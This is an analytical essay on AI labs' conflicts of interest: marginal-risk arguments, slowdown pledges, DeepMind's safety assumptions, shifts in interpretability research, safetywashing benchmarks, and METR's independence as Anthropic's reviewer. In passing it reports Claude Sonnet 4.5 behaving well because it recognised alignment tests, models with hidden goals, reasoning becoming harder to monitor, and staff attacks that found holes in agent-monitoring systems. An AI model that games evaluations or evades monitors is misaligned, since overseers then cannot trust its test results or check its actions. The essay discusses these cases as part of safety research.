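The gap between each lab's marginal risk and the labs' combined risk is largest when their products can replace one another. Suppose five labs sell equally capable models, and there is a 5% chance that a terrorist uses one of the models to build a weapon. If any one lab shut down, the terrorist would use another lab's model and the chance would stay at 5%. All five labs could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they created the whole 5%.

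Each lab that builds frontier AI adds to the total risk of an accident, even if other labs are building it too. If five labs each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 4.9%. Closing one lab would lower that to about 3.9%, a reduction close to the lab's own 1% risk.

Anthropic also reports absolute risk, which prevents the terrorist example from making every developer look harmless. But neither measure includes the harm from acceleration, such as if Anthropic causes a less careful rival to build a dangerous model a year earlier. Marginal risk covers harm from Anthropic's own models, and absolute risk is the risk there would be if every other developer were as careful as Anthropic.

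### OpenAI in 2023 and now

OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), an essay by Sam Altman about artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential, but he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Few of OpenAI's critics were asking for a permanent stop. His argument doesn't address a more serious alternative, a pause of five or ten years.

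Altman also favoured starting early, arguing that building powerful AI while chips are still fairly scarce should make progress more gradual and give people more time to adapt. Anthropic made a version of the same argument in its February footnote. But Anthropic also acknowledged in that report that its reservations of computing power lead suppliers to produce more, so a lab that starts early because chips are scarce helps to end the scarcity.

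In the 2023 essay, Altman did write that leading developers might at some point need outside review before training new systems, and might need to agree to slow the growth of the computing power they used. He gave no date or trigger for either step. He also cited as a safeguard a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI removed when it restructured in 2025. The company is now preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation above $1 trillion.

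OpenAI's recent statements emphasize slowing down more. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and he told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." About two weeks before Altman backed the call, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A company can, without contradiction, sincerely want everyone to slow down together and still refuse to go first. But backing a joint slowdown requires little of OpenAI until one begins, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a loss for safety.

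Amodei likewise wants to slow down but rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims, and someone who doesn't want a pause has less reason to find out whether it could work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had presented the alternative to building AI as losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a more detailed alternative, in which the United States pauses AI research as soon as possible and then tries hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without losing, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This plan may be unrealistic, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has its own proposals to promote. But it includes a response to the danger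 that China races ahead, so a one-sentence rejection of pausing does not refute the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Two critics who worked in the field

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In his view, rushing to align superintelligence would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought the attack on Hugging Face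 had made a slowdown agreement between American labs more achievable.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of Coxon's account while the company was preparing to sell shares. As Nolan reports, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These admissions are more credible because they were unlikely to help the share sale. They support Coxon's claims about the danger and about what people at the labs believe, but they don't show that either man thinks Anthropic should stop, since both still work there.

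A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admits there that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" about his own research. For years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT. His case shows that even an eminent scientist with no frontier company to defend can reason this way when he wants to keep doing work he loves.

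Bengio accepts that safety researchers have real reasons to stay at AI labs, especially access to information and resources. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build frontier AI safely.

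That answers the claim that one developer is safe enough, but not the claim that one is safer than another. If the most careful fifth of a lab's staff left, the lab might slow down or continue with less careful people. Bengio doesn't estimate which is more likely. He also has an interest in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and tells readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

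Bengio quotes another explanation from Coxon, who described to Time an atmosphere "of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to do their own part safely. Resignation differs from motivated reasoning because someone can hate the conclusion that the race is unstoppable and still give up looking for alternatives.

### Founders, recruits and a gap in expectations

Supporters of the labs reply that many founders held these views before they owned shares in the companies. Amodei worked on AI risk as early as 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, and says that he asked himself then whether to work in the field at all. This is good evidence that his concern about risk did not come from his shares, but weaker evidence about his belief that building AI is the right response. By 2016 he had worked in AI for two years in the hope that it would speed up medicine, so he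 had non-financial reasons to want to continue.

Selection can also explain why a lab's staff agree with one another. People who accept the argument apply for jobs, people who reject it mostly don't, and some who change their minds resign, as Coxon did. Even if the staff all reached the same view honestly and independently before they joined, their agreement adds little support for it, because the company would have attracted people who believed it whether or not it was true.

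Selection is hard to separate from other explanations. Suppose, for example, that 90% of a lab's staff but only 50% of the public expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

Better information could explain the gap, because staff use unreleased models and see how quickly they improve. Motivated reasoning could also explain it, since employees have reasons to hope that their work succeeds. A third possible explanation is selection. Half of the public expects such a discovery, compared with 90% of the staff. If people who expect one were nine times as likely to work at the lab as people who don't, selection alone would produce the whole gap. That is plausible, because few people who think AI is overrated apply to an AI lab.

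The pollsters could also ask both groups what AI can already do. If the answers matched, it would be less likely that the public was unaware of AI's current abilities, but staff could still know more about how fast it is improving.

The lab could learn more by asking staff about their expectations when they join and again a year later. If most already held the view when they arrived, selection would explain much of the gap. If their expectations rose only after they gained access to the newest models, information would be the more likely cause. Comparing staff with outside researchers who had the same access but owned no shares would help to detect a financial motive. If AI did make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the staff would have been right, whatever their reasons for expecting it.

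### What a six-week delay costs

Labs also reply that they sometimes act against their own interests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He gave a new example on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

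Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | AI Futures Project's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
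|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | None given |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for the AI Futures Project) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. Such a long delay has so little effect partly because Anthropic continued its other research, and the later training run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime.

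The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could halve its lead even if dangerous capabilities arrived only days later than they otherwise would have. Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious sacrifice, however. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one morning's trading and the shares had just recovered from a fall.

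The estimate also doesn't measure the main benefit Amodei claimed, which was time to improve security and alignment. A delay that led to a well-guarded model could be worthwhile even if it didn't postpone any dangerous capability. Outsiders could judge this if Anthropic published the standard it set in November and how well the model met it before training began.

Even if the delay was expensive, it would mainly be evidence against the theory that Anthropic cares only about money. It would be weaker evidence against bias that comes from belief in a mission, because someone convinced that the world needs Anthropic at the frontier would accept lost revenue, a late model and a smaller lead as long as the company stayed there. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

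## Do research agendas argue backwards from the work their authors want to do?

AI safety researchers also have to justify their projects, usually in an agenda that explains what a group will work on and how the work would help. Suppose a researcher who has spent three years making AI models smaller writes one. The researcher might claim that small models are easier to inspect, so inspectors would find dangerous behaviour sooner and companies would then fix it before release.

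Every step could be true. But the researcher chose compression before thinking about inspection, and someone who started by asking how to find dangerous behaviour might never have thought of compression. Starting with a favourite method is no worse than starting with a hunch, as long as something could still change the researcher's mind.

A reader can check whether an agenda's assumptions happen to be the ones that make its plan feasible, and whether it names any result that would make the researchers stop. The reader can also check how the researchers measure success, because some measures improve whether or not the research achieves its purpose. For example, models meant to be small enough to inspect could get smaller every year even if nobody ever inspected one.

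### DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They state their assumptions and what follows from each.

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers keep building AI in broadly the current way | Work on today's kind of system, and rethink the plan if this changes |
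| AI can exceed human ability | Use AI to help supervise AI |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer safeguards that fit easily into current training |
| AI may greatly speed up research | Let AI take on more of the safety work |
| Abilities grow roughly continuously | Test and correct along the way, without preparing for arbitrarily capable systems |

Two of these assumptions, that AI can exceed human ability and that research may accelerate, make the researchers' job harder, so they did not simply assume whatever was easiest. Critics have focused on the assumption of continuity, which they consider convenient for a company because it lets the company keep building more capable models and fix problems as they appear. They also complain that labs' safety plans never seem to recommend anything that conflicts with racing ahead.

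Shah and colleagues expect AI progress to be continuous, but only in the sense that abilities will grow smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase, not necessarily from one year to the next. If AI researchers could do five years of human research in three months, progress would still count as continuous, but people would have only three months to respond. Shah and colleagues accept this and reply that AI would speed up safety work too. That works only if a lab can trust its AI with safety work and devotes enough computing power to it. OpenAI apparently failed to give its Superalignment team enough computing power.

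They support the assumption with several kinds of evidence:

- **History.** Katja Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps in technology and found several that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress. Given how widely they had searched, they concluded that such a leap in AI was fairly unlikely.
- **Broad tests.** One group predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another found errors of up to 20 points when predicting the effect of ten times more computing power.
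- **Single tasks.** Models sometimes improve suddenly at one task, but they almost never go from guessing to over 90% correct in one step.

Shah and colleagues also argue that big research efforts split into many smaller problems, and that solving one rarely causes a sudden jump in overall progress because the others still limit it.

This makes continuity a plausible assumption as well as a convenient one. But an error of 20 points would matter a great deal if a lab expected its next model to solve 40% of a set of virology problems and it solved 60%. Some readers think continuity is reasonable to believe but not certain enough to assume in a safety case.

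An assumption may be unsafe to rely on even if it is likely to be true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that progress is continuous, and that the plan has a 5% chance of failing if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. The total chance of failure is 4.5% + 8%, or 12.5%, and almost two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case in which progress isn't continuous.

Shah and colleagues nearly say what would refute their assumption, since they can accept sudden improvements only if these are not too large, frequent or general. They also warned that arguments from inability, the kind DeepMind used in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, might soon stop applying. Someone with no stake in the plan could set numerical limits on the size, frequency and generality of improvements, and say in advance what DeepMind should do if a new model exceeds them.

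The choice of scope may protect the company's plans more than any assumption does. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work but leave it out, which is reasonable for a technical paper. The resulting plan covers how a frontier company can build AI more safely, but not whether the company should be building it this fast.

### Interpretability changes direction

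Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. For years, the most ambitious of them hoped to break a model down completely into its components and explain how they produce its behaviour.

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability research would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He already worked on interpretability at Anthropic, so he wrote these reasons down after the work had begun. He was open about this and called his thoughts "pretty scattered and early stage". Such a list is as hard to refute as the long lists of evidence in some safety assessments. The reasons on it can make the field worth pursuing, but only if at least one is strong enough by itself.

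Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticised nearly the whole list. Segerie thought researchers should pursue each goal with whatever method suits it best, rather than expect one method to serve many goals. Interpretability had mostly explained models' behaviour after the fact, and Segerie doubted that it would help predict future systems or catch a deceptive one. Nanda and others gave feedback on the critique.

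The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied under the post that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is often true, but it would justify the compression researcher's work equally well. It is a good reason to let some people follow their curiosity, though it doesn't settle how many of them should work on interpretability.

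Segerie later reviewed the critique claim by claim and became more optimistic about the field, mainly because of progress with sparse autoencoders. These translate a model's internal activity into a long list of possible components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each component would correspond to an idea people could recognise.

Nanda's team, by then at Google DeepMind, was moving the other way. He had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability was one reasonable method among several and probably not the first he would choose. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They said they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own.

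The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately the tool reproduced a model's activity with a given number of components. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be before the tool was useful. Nobody had chosen a score that would count as failure, so the work could look successful as long as the scores kept improving.

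The team learned more when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for something. For example, it predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues reduced the team's work on sparse autoencoders because they no longer thought the tool was useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

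They now recommend "proxy tasks", which are practical tests that stand in for a larger goal. Success at a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the larger goal. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who haven't been told the goal to find it, so everyone will know if the colleagues fail.

A year later, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says this is largely because Anthropic now has real incidents of misbehaviour to investigate, and because reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable as a way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better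 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Did the field correct itself?

Nanda had built much of his reputation on ambitious interpretability, so he had reasons to keep defending it. Instead, his team published what it had got wrong. In the comments, one long-standing sceptic wrote that "Most people pivot quietly" and thanked him.

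The same sceptic thought that the outcome was entirely foreseeable and that the field had let one approach dominate for years. More than two years passed between Segerie's critique and the DeepMind team's announcement. Some of that delay was probably reasonable, because researchers had to build and test sparse autoencoders before they could find the results disappointing, and even Segerie had found the early results encouraging.

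Later results did not support every criticism either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed this awareness by adjusting the model's internal activity, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had found something that ordinary tests missed, which Segerie had doubted interpretability would do. But they used a simple technique based on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work.

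The new direction also suits the teams and their employers. Nanda and colleagues ask how interpretability researchers can have the most impact, so they start from the people and skills they already have. A lab that is about to release a model also has a use for people who can audit it. Neither fact makes the change a mistake, but if the labs' needs were driving it, both teams would probably have made it whatever they had learned about sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team can point to specific predictions that failed, which is evidence that it was responding to results.

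Critics also disagree about whether proxy tasks will help. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will keep whatever scores well and stop trying to understand the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns that a task becomes more likely to drift from the goal it represents as researchers optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give an example themselves. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

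### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A lab can also improve some safety scores without doing any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks followed models' general ability. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

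Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that both rankings put the models in the same order, 0% means no consistent relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

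| Benchmark | What it was meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI, using questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Methods for supervising AI, using hard science questions | 77.7% |
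| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A lab could therefore expect a higher TruthfulQA score just from training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also found that developers used unsuitable tests even when a benchmark's creators had warned against it. For example, Google DeepMind had reported results on a set of bias questions as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included the questions only as a comparison. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

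An improvement in a safety score can be real even if the score correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer, whatever the cause. The correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement either, because the companies with the best models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues argued that such a score can't show whether safety research achieved anything beyond what would have happened anyway.

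Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with its own views about which research matters, and they were especially critical of work on supervising AI. But their method also counted against ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director and one of the paper's authors, had helped create. ETHICS had one of the highest correlations.

The figures are out of date, since the strongest models in the study included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than today's. Later work has mostly supported the general warning. In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that measures what a model believes and then whether it will say something else under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that confuses accuracy with honesty would have overstated their honesty. The 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 showed that a safety score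 can also improve misleadingly when a model gets better at recognising the test.

### When biased researchers help a field

One defence of one-sided agendas is that a field may need them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community can do better when its members don't all choose the approach that looks best.

Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. If all ten work on approach A, they have a 55% chance of success. If six work on A and four work on a less promising approach, B, then A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 30% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, so the field does better with four people on B than with everyone on A.

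In Kitcher's account, selfish motives can produce this division. If the successful researchers share the credit equally, each of the ten on A can expect 5.5% of it, while each of the four on B can expect 7.5%. Some ambitious people would therefore choose the neglected approach. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly argues that people who think the field should push ahead without stopping to analyse its models should still hope that somebody else disagrees.

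Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber similarly argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and judge others' arguments. In their view, this makes people biased and lazy when they defend their own opinions, but more demanding when they hear someone else's. Only about 10% of people working alone solve a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one study that Mercier and Sperber cite, about three-quarters of groups solved it.

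Kitcher's argument requires researchers to spread across different approaches. AI safety has many approaches, but the field doesn't always divide its effort among them well. Even Nanda's team concluded that it hadn't in the case of sparse autoencoders.

Mercier and Sperber's argument also requires real disagreement, because people who already agree tend to strengthen one another's views. Public debate about AI safety meets this condition fairly well, since researchers post detailed attacks on each other's agendas and often get detailed replies. But they may still share assumptions they never argue about. Ren and colleagues noted that research on supervising superhuman AI had attracted interest from effective altruists at DeepMind and Anthropic but only limited interest from other AI researchers.

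The logic puzzle also has an answer that everyone can recognise once someone explains it. Interpretability researchers could settle whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools because they could test both on the same model. Nobody can yet run an equivalent test on a system much smarter than people, so advocates of rival plans for controlling such a system can keep disagreeing in good faith. Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test beforehand, can help only when there is a test they can run.

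Even where these conditions hold, they justify bias only in people exploring an idea, not in whoever decides whether it works well enough to rely on. The four researchers on approach B can overrate it without much harm, because the other six are still working on A. But if a lab releases a dangerous model because it trusts B, the work on A may come too late.

Correction also takes time. Nanda published his list in March 2022 and announced his team's change of direction in December 2025, three years and nine months later. If another major agenda were mistaken and the field began to question it today, correcting it at the same speed would take until September 2030. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive before then.

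## Does it matter who appoints and pays the reviewer?

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic decides what METR may see. Companies in many other industries also choose who checks them, and usually pay them too. The best evidence on the effects of changing this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to send the regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom each factory hired and paid itself. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was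 less than the cost of taking the measurements at most plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** They picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
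2. **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** An independent technical agency made surprise visits to measure the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat check, but not which ones the agency would choose.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks.

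The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of those plants to find out how honest their audits were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Auditors often put the false readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions most.

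Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together. They found some non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. The changes may also have depended on one another. For example, an auditor who received a flat fee and didn't expect repeat checks could have invented the readings and still been paid. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

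### Auditors who believe what they report

In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that honest accountants drift towards their clients' views without noticing, because they interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour.

In one of their experiments, students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The experimenters then asked for private estimates of the company's value and promised a reward for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors. The students had nothing to gain from exaggerating in private, so they probably believed their figures. The design resembles that of the motorcycle lawsuit experiment,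 which Loewenstein also helped to run. The replication of that experiment found a much weaker effect, which is a reason for caution about the size of this one.

Harsher penalties for dishonesty would do little to reduce this kind of bias, because the auditors think they are being honest. The Gujarat reforms might do more, because random assignment and central payment weaken the auditor's tie to the client, and a repeat check exposes a wrong reading whether the auditor invented it or sincerely misjudged it. But the Gujarat results are mainly evidence about lying. A pollution reading leaves less room for interpretation than a company's value does, and the same auditors reported differently under different rules, so many of them probably knew when a reading was false.

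Judging the risk from an AI model is much more like judging the company's value. A reviewer has to decide how much weight to give a staff survey or a model's failure on a test, and honest people can disagree about that. If Bazerman and his colleagues are right, a lab's reviewers could come to share its view even if nobody at the lab pressures them.

### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR did not at first want to be seen as an auditor. After it tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that the tests were informal pilots and that it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its role has since grown, and its terms with Anthropic have changed.

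| Work | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Review of May 2026 | Could redact the text or veto the whole review | No redactions, no veto |
| Review of 20 October 2026 | Could redact the text or veto the whole review | No redactions, no veto |
| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

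METR explained in an appendix to its May review that Anthropic had a general veto because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR said it hoped to limit Anthropic to redactions in future. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked under a veto. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on their draft, but did not change any conclusions.

A veto can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 reviews of a lab, five of them damning, and the lab blocks four of those five. Readers see one damning review out of 16 and conclude that the lab does badly about 6% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. Anthropic's terms in May partly guarded against this by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why.

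In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had used private negotiations to seek significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

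Two days after that report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can still require redactions.

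Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff into its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held around fifteen interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

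These terms are better than a veto because Anthropic could not hide an unwelcome conclusion, and METR did publish one. But readers can't check how METR reached that conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White accepts that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because sharing trade secrets with a parliamentary committee is risky. It is less clear why a second technical evaluator,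 bound by the same confidentiality rules as METR, could not read the full evidence and say publicly whether it agreed.

### Who pays the reviewers

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence. It considers evaluators independent if they own no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Its own evaluators meet this standard to different degrees.

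METR is fairly independent of the labs financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR says on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a lab's fees to survive.

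METR does have older ties to people now at the labs. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic, helped run that foundation at the time. The grant is small compared with METR's current funding and is weak evidence of influence today, but AI safety is a small field, and reviewers will often know the people whose work they review.

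Accenture, a consulting company, is much further from meeting Anthropic's standard. Anthropic chose it in September as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside Anthropic. Accenture will test models and their safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the models it evaluates.

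Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement, saying that money for evaluators should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. That explains why it pays Accenture for now, but not why it first chose a company with so much other business at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings which suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. The study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

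Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic can have power over an evaluator without paying it, because Anthropic controls access to its unreleased models and internal data. METR could replace a lost fee with donations, but donors can't provide that access.

### Can a reviewer be a real check on the lab that invited it?

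Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or laws, labs could dictate how outsiders examine their systems and leave evaluators at the labs' mercy. On this view, METR can't be a real check on Anthropic however honest its staff are, because Anthropic chose METR, controls what it sees, and could end the arrangement.

METR's record fits this criticism in one respect, because it has faulted parts of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed each time that the overall risk was low. Readers would expect this if the risk really was low, but they would expect much the same from reviewers who had drifted towards Anthropic's view and criticised its reports without disputing the conclusion. In Gujarat, people could use a second measurement of pollution to distinguish a clean plant from a lenient auditor, but nobody has a comparable measurement of catastrophic risk.

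Other parts of METR's record are hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs have captured it. While Anthropic still held a veto, METR publicly judged the company's evidence about automated research inadequate. In November it contradicted Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR also lists projects in which its staff attacked the labs' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. One employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, and a later project with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found more at OpenAI. These results are strong evidence that METR looks for faults, because there is little room for judgement about whether an attack on a monitoring system worked.

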